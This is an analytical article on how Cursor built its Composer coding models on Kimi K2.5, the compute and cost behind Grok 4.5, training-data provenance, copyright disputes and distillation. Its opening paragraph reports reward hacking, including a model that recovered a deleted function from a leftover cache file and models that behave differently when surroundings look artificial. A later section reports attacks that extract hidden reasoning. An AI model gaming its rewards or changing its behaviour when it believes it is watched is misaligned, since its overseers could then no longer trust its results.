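Scoring is also where the method most often goes wrong, because a model can find ways to earn the reward without doing the task. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which ran part of the training, told Sequoia Capital that "RL is really good at encouraging cheating". Cassano added that models sometimes behave differently when their surroundings look artificial. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how the next version, when asked to rebuild a feature deleted from a program, instead found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered a deleted function signature from it. Cursor caught such cases with automated monitoring, but a company with less to spend on it might well miss them.

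The engineering is demanding too. Kimi K2.5, the base of Composer 2, is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many specialised parts. Tiny rounding differences can send a token through different parts in the copy being trained than in the copy that generated the answer. Training then adjusts weights that played no role in the answer. To address this, Cursor and Fireworks recorded which parts were used to generate the answer and reused most of those selections in training.

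### How Cursor built Composer 2

Cursor's first two models of this kind, Composer 1 (October 2025) and Composer 1.5 (February 2026), relied on reinforcement learning alone. For Composer 2, it added continued pretraining. Before that, it compared three open-weight models as possible bases, with these results from *Composer 2 Technical Report*:

| Test | DeepSeek V3.2 | Kimi K2.5 | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
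| Coding knowledge (higher is better) | 68.9% | 83.2% | 79.2% |
| Error in tracking a file through many edits (lower is better) | 66 | 86 | 92 |
| Error in predicting Cursor's private code (lower is better) | 11.75 million | 13.81 million | 14.11 million |

Cursor ignored the usual benchmarks for coding agents because reinforcement learning can change those scores drastically. It chose K2.5 because the model was generally strong and ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger (2026) gave a simpler account on X, writing that K2.5 had "proved to be the strongest" on tests of perplexity, which measure how well a model predicts text. The published results do not support that, since DeepSeek V3.2 predicted Cursor's code better, but Sanger may have had other tests in mind.

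Most of the continued pretraining used code in sequences of 32,000 tokens. A shorter phase extended this to 256,000, followed by brief fine-tuning on coding tasks. To test whether continued pretraining would help, the researchers gave three copies of a smaller Qwen model different amounts of it, then put each through the same reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better also received higher rewards during reinforcement learning. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only three runs of a much smaller model.

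The reinforcement learning updated all the weights and never used the same task prompt twice. It also trained the model to handle sessions too long to process at once. When the text approaches the model's length limit, the model writes a summary and continues from that. The final reward applies to the summaries as well as the code, so training favours summaries that keep what the model will need.

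In Cursor's tests, both the model's average score and its best score over many attempts rose during reinforcement learning. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush takes this as a sign that the model was learning new ways to solve problems. Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do, in which case the average score should rise while the best score stays flat.

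The finished model's scores, in percent, look like this beside those of its base and its predecessor:

| Test | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot | Composer 1.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 44.2 | 61.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 65.9 | 73.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 61.7 |

The largest gain is on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions. The tasks are private, so K2.5 cannot have been trained on them. They are also more realistic than most, since the median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the two public SWE-bench tests. But Cursor designed the test and trained Composer 2 in the harness it uses for testing. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scores 8.6 points above K2.5 in Cursor's harness, but only 0.7 points above the score Moonshot reports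 for K2.5. Much of the improvement on that test may therefore come from fitting the model to the harness. The gain on Terminal-Bench is harder to explain that way, because Composer 2 scores well above both figures for K2.5.

*The Base Model Controversy Behind Composer 2* (2026), a blog essay, suggests that reinforcement learning alone had begun to produce diminishing returns. Composer 1.5 used twenty times as much reinforcement learning as Composer 1 and scored 6.2 points higher on CursorBench, while Composer 2 gained another 17.1 points. The guess is reasonable, but Composer 2 also started from a newer base model, so it is impossible to tell from the scores how much Composer 2's continued pretraining contributed.

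### The undisclosed base

Cursor launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026 with a post that called it "frontier-level" and credited the company's "first continued pretraining run". The post did not name the model that Cursor had continued to train. VentureBeat reported that within hours a developer known as Fynn intercepted Cursor's traffic and found that the model's internal name included "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor soon blocked such interception, which would have left outsiders to look for evidence in the model's behaviour, but Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, had already confirmed the connection. Sanger called the omission "a miss" and promised to name the base model next time.

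Cursor has not fully explained why it left the name out. The Decoder suspects in *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) that the company did not want to admit it could not build a frontier model itself. VentureBeat points to Cursor's valuation of nearly $30 billion as an AI research company, and to customers who might worry about a Chinese model. Both explanations are plausible and compatible.

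The omission also raised the question of whether Cursor had complied with K2.5's licence, whose display clause covers derivative works and applies above $20 million in monthly revenue. *The Base Model Controversy Behind Composer 2* puts Cursor's revenue at around $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month, and notes that the interface did not mention Kimi. Two Moonshot employees wrote that Cursor had no authorisation, then deleted their posts.

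On 20 March, however, Moonshot's official account congratulated Cursor and said, in a statement that Willison reproduces, that Cursor used K2.5 through Fireworks "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". Cursor therefore probably had permission to use the model, but it is unclear whether it had to display the name, because the statement did not give the terms of the partnership. A company can avoid this problem by choosing a base model with a simpler licence. Cognition, which owns the rival coding tool Windsurf, is widely thought to have built its SWE-1.5 model on GLM-4.6, whose MIT licence has no revenue threshold.

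### Composer 2.5

When Cursor released Composer 2.5 later in 2026, it named the base model, which was the same K2.5 checkpoint it had used for Composer 2. Improvements over Composer 2 must therefore have come from Cursor's own work. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks and a new way of correcting particular mistakes. A single reward at the end of a session with hundreds of steps gives little information about which step was wrong. For example, if the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, Cursor inserts a reminder of the available tools at that point and calculates how the reminder changes the model's next-token probabilities. It then trains the model, without the reminder, towards those new probabilities.

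Cursor's product page, *Composer*, reports that the model's score rose from 52.2% to 63.2% on a harder version of CursorBench and from 73.7% to 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual. On Artificial Analysis' independent index for coding agents, Composer 2.5 scored 63, behind Claude Opus 4.7 at 67 and GPT-5.5 at 65, each in its own developer's harness and at a high reasoning setting. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Composer 2.5's fast version cost $0.44 per task, compared with $4.14 for Opus 4.7. By then, Cursor had started training a larger model from scratch.

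### Did a quarter of the compute come from Kimi?

Robinson confirmed that Composer 2 was built on K2.5 and added that only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model came from the base, with the rest coming from Cursor's training. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reported this correctly. The Decoder instead wrote that a quarter of the *pretraining* came from the base, which would mean that Cursor added at least 46.5 trillion tokens to the 15.5 trillion used to pretrain K2. Robinson's figure includes reinforcement learning, so Cursor's continued pretraining could have been far smaller.

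Anyone can make a rough check. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the weights that are active for a given token count, which for K2 is 32 billion. With the token count given by Digital Applied (2026), the original K2 took

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations.

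This figure leaves out the further training that turned K2 into K2.5, so it is a minimum for the base model. If the base model accounted for a quarter of the total compute, Composer 2 took at least 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, and Cursor contributed at least about 9 × 10²⁴ of them. If the step from K2 to K2.5 took as much compute as K2 itself, all of these figures double.

Robinson's claim is quite feasible, though only Cursor can confirm it. Cassano said that Cursor had tens of thousands of GPUs. If each carried out 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, a fairly cautious assumption for the Nvidia B300 chips Cursor used at low precision, 10,000 of them would need about ten days to reach the minimum figure.

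The claim is also imprecise. Robinson did not say whether "compute" meant operations, chip-hours or money, and these can give different shares because newer chips perform low-precision operations more cheaply. It is also unclear whether he counted the computing needed to generate the model's attempts during reinforcement learning, which Cassano estimated at about a third as much as the training itself when the system runs efficiently. Sanger described Cursor's training as "a 4x scale-up". That matches Robinson's figure if the total was four times the base, but if Cursor's own training was four times the base, the base was a fifth of the total.

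Cursor says its own training made up 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5. If it counted the base model's compute the same way as before, its training almost doubled, from three times the base's compute to 5.7 times. The minimum compute for the whole model rises to about 2.0 × 10²⁵ operations.

### Why a share of compute is not a share of capability

Cursor's training probably accounts for less than three-quarters of what Composer 2 can do, because early computation in training usually improves a model much more than later computation. Cursor's researchers found that the model's error in predicting their code fell in proportion to the logarithm of the compute, so each further improvement of the same size requires several times as much compute as the one before.

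The order of the training matters as well, because Cursor's reinforcement learning depended on K2.5. If it had started from random weights, almost every attempt would have failed and there would have been hardly anything to reward. K2.5 is a capable general model even without Cursor's work, scoring at least 65.1% on SWE-bench Multilingual. Benchmark scores don't provide a way to divide the credit either, because the gap between the two models varies by benchmark. K2.5 reaches 59% of Composer 2's score on CursorBench but between 88% and 99% of it on SWE-bench Multilingual, depending on whose figure for K2.5 one uses.

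Counting operations also leaves out the experiments that came before the final run. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. If Moonshot's spending followed a similar pattern, the company used several times as much computing to develop its models as the final runs required, and Cursor benefited from that work by starting from K2.5.

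## Why have some developers begun training their own models?

Cursor avoided the cost of pretraining by starting from Kimi K2.5, but when it released Composer 2.5, it also disclosed that it was training "a significantly larger model from scratch" with SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. A model trained from scratch starts from random weights, so its developer has to pay for all the training that an open-weight base would have provided for free.

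According to Sequoia Capital, Cursor had earlier wanted to devote all of a model's limited capacity to software engineering. But the new model was trained on finance and legal work as well as code.

### From a compute agreement to Grok 4.5

In April 2026 Cursor announced that it would train models on Colossus, SpaceX's group of data centres, because it had "been bottlenecked by compute". Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026) reported that SpaceX had obtained the right either to buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or to pay $10 billion for the companies' joint work. Benzinga's *Why Did SpaceX Buy Cursor?* reported that the companies signed a "Compute Agreement" on 19 April, the same day that Cursor's parent company granted the purchase option. The merger filing does not disclose the agreement's terms, so it is unclear what, if anything, Cursor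 paid for the chips, or who would have owned the resulting model if SpaceX had not bought the company.

On 16 June, SpaceX confirmed its purchase of Cursor, and Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, described the new model at a company event. He said it had 1.5 trillion weights and was trained on more than 100,000 GPUs, using 10 to 20 times as much compute as Cursor's earlier models. These figures come from *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor甩出1.5万亿参数“核弹”* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model* also reported that Cursor had not built the model on an open-source one.

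The model came out on 8 July as Grok 4.5, under SpaceX's brand rather than Cursor's. It is clearly the one Truell described, because it has the same number of weights and Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says the two companies trained it jointly. The number of chips is less certain. Quartz (2026) reported "tens of thousands" of Nvidia GB300s, which could be consistent with Truell's figure if some stages of training used more chips. The claim that the model started from random weights rests on the companies' own statements.

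In April, PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026) inferred that when SpaceX and Cursor spoke of "work together" without giving specifics, they meant training a coding model on xAI's computers. Cursor's May announcement largely confirmed this. In June, some developers guessed that the companies would train one base model and then tune it separately for Cursor and for Grok. Nothing in the release supported that guess, since Grok 4.5 appeared under one name in both Cursor and SpaceX's coding tool, Grok Build.

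### How good was it?

Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) ranks Grok 4.5 behind Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on the company's main index. On its coding agent index, Grok 4.5 scored 76, level with GPT-5.5 and just below Fable 5. It cost $2.49 per task, compared with $5.07 for GPT-5.5 and $11.80 for Fable 5, because it used far fewer tokens and each token was cheaper. It answered 52% of factual questions correctly, up from 35% for Grok 4.3. But its hallucination rate, which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have declined to answer, rose from 25% to 54%.

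It is hard to tell how much Cursor gained by pretraining. Composer 2.5 scored 63 on the coding index when GPT-5.5 scored 65. By July GPT-5.5 was at about 76, so the index or the settings had evidently changed, and only the models' positions relative to GPT-5.5 are comparable. By that measure, Grok 4.5 closed a two-point gap with at least ten times as much compute. This understates the gain, because Grok 4.5 can do many things that Composer 2.5 was not designed to do. CursorBench would have allowed a more direct comparison, but Cursor left it out after discovering that the training data accidentally included an old copy of its own code.

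Grok 4.6, released on 12 August, scored 61 on the main index, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and one or two points below Anthropic's best models, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor two days later. The companies then trained Grok 4.7 on a larger base model. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports that the model beats Claude Fable 5.1 on three of seven tests and trails it on four, including a test of long tasks in a computer terminal, where it scores 37.6% to Fable's 57.9%.

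### Reasons to own a model, and reasons to pretrain one

A company can want its own model without wanting to pretrain one. Several of the usual explanations for Cursor's decision to pretrain apply equally to Composer 2.5, which Cursor could already run, change and price as it liked.

The most obvious of these is competition from suppliers. Cursor offered its customers Claude and OpenAI's models, while Anthropic and OpenAI sold their own coding tools, Claude Code and Codex. *SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor for $60 billion* (Nusca, 2026) names both among the rivals SpaceX wanted to challenge. Such a supplier can raise its prices or keep its best features for its own tool. Other software companies have the same worry. Fitz Nowlan, an executive at SmartBear, told Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, that open-weight models avoid the risk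 of an AI lab creating a competing product. But Nowlan was considering using an open-weight model, not pretraining one, and Cursor already had an open-weight model in Kimi. Competition therefore explains Composer much better than it explains Grok 4.5.

Cost per token is a similar case. Cursor charged $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens for standard Composer 2.5. Grok 4.5, the model trained from scratch, was more expensive at $2 and $6. It was still much cheaper than Claude Opus 5, which cost $5 and $25, and may have lowered the price of work that was too hard for Composer. After the acquisition, Cursor (2026) said that SpaceX's GPUs would let it build stronger models that were also "more economical to run". Some of that saving presumably comes from owning the chips, which would make an adapted model cheaper too.

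Cursor's usage data is a better reason to pretrain. The training data for Grok 4.5 included trillions of tokens recording how developers and coding agents worked in Cursor. For comparison, Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens in total. Cursor could have added its records to an existing model through continued pretraining, but a developer that starts from scratch can choose the whole training mixture. Notes on a talk by Cursor's Lee Robinson, published by AI Engineer (2026), link the move to full pretraining with Composer 2.5's remaining behavioural weaknesses and with plans to use broader data. A developer that chooses the whole mixture may still not know everything in it, as the accident with CursorBench showed.

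Only pretraining gives a developer full control over architecture. K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token, and those numbers largely determine how much memory and computing it needs. Further training changes the values of the weights but not this structure. Developers can shrink or enlarge an existing model, but only within limits. Truell said that Cursor loved open source, but that starting from scratch gave it control of every variable and let it tune the model more closely to its most important workloads. This is the motive that Cursor stated most directly and the one that an open-weight base is least able to satisfy.

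Licence terms may have played some part, though the evidence is thin. Cursor was in a public dispute over K2.5's licence only a month before the April agreement. Moonshot released its stricter terms for K3 in late July, when Grok 4.5 was already on sale, so they cannot have influenced the decision, though they would matter to a company choosing a base model now.

A developer that builds on Chinese models could lose access to new ones, although none of Cursor's announcements of the joint model mentions this concern. Nobody can take back the copies of K2.5 that Cursor already has, but Moonshot could keep its next model closed, and American politicians have proposed limits on Chinese models. Customers may object to Chinese models before either restriction takes effect. Harman Kaur, the chief technology officer of the security company Tanium, told Kulp that Chinese open-weight models "tend to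 perform better" but was not sure that Tanium wanted to provide them to customers. Developers can also lose access to closed American models, as happened in June when Anthropic withdrew its newest models worldwide after a US export order.

### Microsoft, Poolside and Cognition

Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in June 2026 that start-ups with revenue were turning to pretraining. He follows the AI chip market closely and may well hear of such plans early, but this is one observer's claim. Cursor fits it, but other clear examples are harder to find, partly because a company can put its own name on a model it did not pretrain.

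Microsoft, by its own account, trained a reasoning model starting from random weights. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* says that the company trained the model "from the ground up" and without distillation, meaning without training it on the outputs of other developers' models. *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*, in the newsletter The Batch, calls it Microsoft's first reasoning model that the company neither distilled nor fine-tuned from another developer's model.

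Microsoft's motives differ from Cursor's. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had barred it from doing its own research on artificial general intelligence and capped the computing power it could use to train a model. When those limits ended, Microsoft set up a team to build frontier models. It also wanted models that suited its own chips and were trained on data it could trace. According to The Stack, licensed data lets Microsoft offer business customers less risk from copyright claims. Microsoft is an established company, however, and it still resells other companies' models.

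Poolside, which makes coding models, also trains from scratch. ZenML's *Scaling Model Training Through Recursive Self-Improvement and Agent-Driven Research Automation* (2026) reports that fewer than 70 researchers at Poolside can take a model from nothing to release in five to eight weeks. Poolside's Laguna S model has 118 billion weights and uses 8 billion for each token. The page dates Composer 2.5 to 2024, two years too early, so its other details deserve some caution. If they are right, a fairly small company can pretrain a model well below the size of Grok 4.5. But Poolside's business is building models, so its example is weak evidence that product companies are starting to train their own.

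Cognition, Cursor's competitor, seems to have kept adapting existing models instead of training one from random weights. Its SWE-1.5 model probably started from GLM-4.6. Thomson Reuters also adapted an existing model, Qwen, to make the one that carries its name.

### What each route costs

Neither SpaceX nor Cursor has published the cost of training Grok 4.5, but their statements about compute allow a rough estimate. Build Fast with AI (2026) describes a chart in which Cursor attributed 7.5% of Composer 2.5's compute to K2, another 7.5% to the step from K2 to K2.5, and 85% to its own training. K2's pretraining took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations, so Composer 2.5 as a whole took about

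3.0 × 10²⁴ ÷ 0.075 = 4.0 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is twice the minimum calculated from K2 alone. If Truell's "10 to 20 times" refers to this total, Grok 4.5 took between 4 × 10²⁶ and 8 × 10²⁶ operations. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second completes 3.6 × 10¹⁸ in an hour, so the run would have needed roughly 110 to 220 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the price Ai2 used for Olmo 3, it would have cost between $220 million and $440 million.

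The release came 80 days after the Compute Agreement, and 100,000 such chips would take 46 to 93 days to finish the run. The companies also needed some of that time for testing, so the lower end is more likely unless the chips were faster than assumed. However, the newest chips probably cost more than $2 an hour to rent, which would raise the cost estimate.

| Model | Starting point | Cost of the training run | Basis |
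|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters' legal model | Qwen | Under $0.45 million | Company's figure |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion weights | Random weights | $2.75 million | Chip-hours at $2 |
| Composer 2.5, Cursor's training only | Kimi K2.5 | About $19 million | Estimate from compute, at $2 |
| Grok 4.5 | Random weights | About $220–440 million | Estimate from compute, at $2 |

The cost of training depends more on a model's size than on whether the developer starts from scratch or from an existing model. Ai2 pretrained a small model for less than Cursor probably spent adapting a large one. But pretraining a frontier model costs perhaps 12 to 23 times as much as Cursor's adaptation did.

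The final run is also only part of the expense. Thomson Reuters' run accounted for about 1% of a $40 million project. Epoch AI estimates that final runs made up roughly 10 to 23% of research computing at three AI companies. If the same were true of Grok 4.5, its research computing would have cost about $1 billion to $4.4 billion, while Cursor's revenue was about $2 billion a year. SpaceX had already paid for much of what the project needed, including the data centres and the experience of training earlier Grok models. According to the accounts that Jim Edwards summarised in Nusca's newsletter, OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, about 480 times the cost of Thomson Reuters' entire project.

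### How general is the shift?

Most companies that customise models have not followed Cursor. Lorica found that the firms he studied were "generally not" pretraining general models from scratch. Cisco continued the training of a small Llama model on cybersecurity text. Reddit used Nova Forge, an Amazon service that gives customers checkpoints of Amazon's models to train further. Even a company that wants deep changes to a closed model may therefore not have to train a new one from scratch.

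Many businesses have also moved towards open-weight models in 2026. The cloud company Vercel runs a gateway that passes developers' requests to models from many suppliers. In *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reports that open-weight models handled less than 10% of the gateway's tokens in December 2025, 36% in July 2026 and 56% in August. They accounted for only 14% of estimated spending that month, and he calculates that a closed-model token cost about 7.8 times as much as an open-weight one on average.

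These figures are little evidence about pretraining, because a company that runs its own model has no need to send requests through Vercel. The data would therefore not include an in-house model, whether its owner had adapted it or trained it from scratch. Developers who use a gateway can also switch models more easily than most businesses. Kulp's interviews suggest slower change elsewhere. Scott Likens of the consultancy PwC did not yet see open-weight models in use "at scale", and Ara Kharazian, an economist at the expense platform Ramp, called the growth in business spending on them "marginal but meaningful". Kharazian also said that adoption spikes when a new Chinese model attracts attention. Moonshot had released K3's weights at the end of July, which may explain some of the August jump in Vercel's figures.

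The evidence suggests that pretraining frontier models is still rare among product companies, while the use of open-weight models is growing quickly from a low base.

### When adaptation is the better choice

For most companies, adapting an existing model makes more sense because developers keep releasing good base models. When Grok 4.6 came out, it scored just above Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis' main index, and both cost $0.84 per task. Companies that could accept K3's licence had been able to download it as a base two weeks earlier. A developer that pretrains its own model has to keep paying to stay ahead of the models others give away.

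Iz Beltagy of Ai2 told Kulp that open models appeal most to two kinds of business. Those in regulated industries such as healthcare often need to keep data on their own systems, and those with a lot of traffic and user data want to reduce the cost of each request. Neither kind of business needs to pretrain a model. An adapted model doesn't have to handle every task either. Thomson Reuters, for example, makes only limited use of its own model.

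Even adapting an open-weight model takes a fair amount of use to pay for itself. At Vercel's average prices, an open-weight token costs about 87% less than a closed one. To recover the cost of a $40 million adaptation project, a company would have to move about $46 million of closed-model spending to its adapted model. For a $1 billion pretraining programme, it would have to move about $1.15 billion. A company could get much of the saving from adaptation by using an unmodified open-weight model, so the adapted model also has to perform noticeably better.

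Pretraining is easier to justify when a company already has the chips, has enough data of its own to change what the model learns, and wants an architecture that no open-weight model offers. SpaceX and Cursor together met all three conditions, while Cursor alone met only some of them.

### Depending on whoever owns the chips

Cursor needed more chips than it could get by itself, and SpaceX, which owned the chips, eventually bought the company. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* presents the purchase as part of a plan to control every stage of the business, from making chips to selling coding software. ABI Research expects Cursor to keep offering other companies' models but to favour Grok. If so, Cursor's customers may rely more heavily on a single supplier than they did when Composer ran on Kimi.

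Relying on a compute owner also differs from relying on an open-weight base. Moonshot could not withdraw K2.5 from Cursor, and several companies could host it. A developer that loses access to its training cluster keeps its finished weights but may have nowhere to train the next model.

The leading closed developers have the same problem. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. SpaceX competes directly with Anthropic in coding tools, and either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Even Colossus, which SpaceX's AI arm built unusually fast, took 122 days to reach its first 100,000 GPUs.

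## What does a model trained from scratch still inherit from earlier data and models?

Grok 4.5 started from random weights, so it contains none of Kimi K2.5's weights. But its training data included records from Cursor, where customers' coding agents had been running on Claude, OpenAI's models and Composer. Unless the companies removed those models' replies from the data, Grok 4.5 learned partly from its competitors' output.

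A model trained from scratch doesn't inherit another model's weights, but it can still inherit from text and code that people wrote and from text that other models produced. A developer can also license its data and exclude other models' outputs, as Microsoft says it did for its reasoning model, but those are separate decisions that outsiders find harder to check.

A developer that starts from someone else's weights also takes on the other two kinds of inheritance, because the weights reflect everything in the base model's training. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that developers struggle to remove it later. Cursor could add to what K2.5 had learned, but it had no reliable way to remove the influence of a particular book or web page.

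### One web crawl, many models

Common Crawl, a non-profit, has been copying large parts of the web since 2008 and gives the copies away. In 2019 Google filtered that April's crawl into a corpus called C4. The filter kept pages that looked like English and lines that ended in a punctuation mark. It deleted repeated passages and dropped any page containing a word from a list of obscenities. About 156 billion tokens remained.

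Google trained its T5 model on C4, a dataset drawn from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot of the web. Meta used C4 for 15% of the training mix of the first LLaMA and took another 67% from other Common Crawl snapshots. Ai2 included C4 in the data for its first OLMo. These models share no weights, but the same web pages may have influenced all of them.

Developers who download C4 today also inherit its filter's mistakes, though they made none of the filtering choices. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) estimated that the obscenity list had removed 42% of documents in African American English but only about 6% of those in white American English. The paper also found that C4 contained answers to some standard benchmarks and many patents machine-translated into English.

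Personal data spreads the same way. Truffle Security, a company that looks for leaked passwords, found nearly 12,000 working passwords and access keys in Common Crawl's December 2024 archive. Deleting a page from a website does not remove it from the archive, from corpora built from the archive, or from models trained on those corpora. Models will never reproduce most of this data word for word, but they can reproduce some of it. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) estimated that EleutherAI's GPT-J had memorised at least 1% of its training data.

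### Books3 and the Anthropic settlement

That training data was The Pile, which EleutherAI assembled from 22 sources and published at the end of 2020. One source, Books3, held about 196,000 books from a pirate site. Shawn Presser, an independent programmer, had compiled it so that small developers could have something like the book collections he believed OpenAI was using. Meta used Books3 for the first LLaMA and named it in the model's paper. That disclosure gave authors a basis for suing, and Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and others did so in July 2023. The next month a Danish anti-piracy group got the main copy of Books3 taken offline, but this didn't affect models already trained on it.

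In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had offered no good evidence that Llama hurt the market for their books. He suggested that authors with better evidence could often win. Two days earlier, in a similar case against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup had held that training on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library out of pirated copies was not. Anthropic had downloaded Books3 and then more than seven million copies of books from two larger pirate libraries.

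Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 books. The settlement covers books from the two larger libraries, because Alsup had not allowed a class action over Books3. Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files but could keep its models. It therefore paid for how it had obtained the books, a risk that a developer training from scratch takes on directly.

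A company that only builds on someone else's weights does not download the books used to train them. Whether it is still exposed to copyright claims depends on whether the weights count as a copy, and European courts disagreed about this within a week in November 2025. The High Court in London held that the weights of Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, while a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised.

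### What cleaner data costs

The most cautious approach is to use only text whose licence allows it. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. To test it, they trained two models with 7 billion weights, both called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The Comma models roughly matched Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size with similar amounts of training. They did fairly well on academic knowledge and code but worse on everyday common sense. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, performed far better.

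The disadvantage of training on licensed text seems to come less from its quality than from how little of it there is. The licences can also be unreliable, because people sometimes post others' work under an open licence without the right to do so.

Apertus, which two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025, follows a looser rule. Mozilla cites it as a national model whose weights, data and training code are all public. Its developers used ordinary web text but excluded sites that had blocked AI crawlers by January 2025, and they removed those sites' pages from older crawls too. They also changed the training loss to skip some tokens, which makes it harder for the model to memorise long passages. The larger version has 70 billion weights. It scored about the same as Llama 3.1 on the developers' tests of general language understanding, but was weaker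 than the best models of its size at mathematics and code.

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured more directly how respecting such refusals affects performance in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*. They trained pairs of models with 1.5 billion weights, with and without the sites that had opted out. General knowledge hardly suffered, but leaving out the major publishers hurt performance in biomedicine. The models were small, and leaving out rare material might hurt a larger model more. Apertus's training data also includes copyrighted pages whose owners never objected, so the model carries more legal risk than Comma.

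### Text written by other models

Developers often train on model-written text deliberately. Ai2 started Olmo 3 from random weights, but many of the worked examples in its post-training came from DeepSeek and Qwen models. Ai2 also trained the reasoning model on pairs of better and worse answers, taking the better ones from a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and the worse ones from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion.

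Developers can also use a model to rewrite human text so that a new model learns more from it. Moonshot did this with factual passages before pretraining Kimi K2, having a model rewrite them in different styles. In a trial, an early version of K2 trained once on each of ten rewrites answered 28.9% of short factual questions correctly, compared with 23.8% for a version trained ten times on the original text.

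Developers also collect model-written text by accident. Graphite, a marketing firm, ran an AI detector on 65,000 articles from Common Crawl and estimated that AI was writing about half of new articles by late 2024. Detectors make mistakes, and the sample doesn't represent the whole web. Still, a developer who uses a recent crawl is almost certainly training on some output from ChatGPT and its competitors. This is one reason a model may call itself ChatGPT without having been distilled from it, which makes a model's ancestry harder to test.

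### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. At each point in a text, the teacher gives every possible next token v a probability p(v), and the student gives it a probability q(v). If the developer can see all the teacher's probabilities, it can train the student to minimise

L_full = −Σ p(v) log q(v),

which is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Developers often soften both sets of probabilities first, so that unlikely tokens count for more. If the developer has only the teacher's text, it uses the one token y that the teacher actually wrote:

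L_text = −log q(y).

Suppose the teacher gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. L_full is 0.99. L_text is 0.92 if the teacher writes the first or second token and 1.61 if it writes the third. Over many samples, L_text also averages 0.99, so both methods train the student towards the teacher's probabilities. But a single written token doesn't show how likely the others were, so the developer needs many more examples to teach the student the same amount.

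Anyone who holds the teacher's weights can compute its full probabilities, although the teacher and student normally need the same token vocabulary to use them for distillation. Closed developers reveal at most a few of the highest probabilities, so their competitors have to train on text. The loss for training on that text, L_text, is the same one used in ordinary pretraining, so only the origin of the text would show that distillation had taken place, not the training program.

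The most valuable text for training another model is usually the reasoning a model writes before its answer, so OpenAI and Anthropic now show customers at most a summary of it. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that when OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, those given the exact reasoning beat those given summaries. In OpenAI's own attack tests, attempts to extract the hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

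### Anthropic's allegations

AI companies regularly use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about secretly distilling a competitor's model. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers and grade answers, with the grades providing what would be rewards for reinforcement learning.

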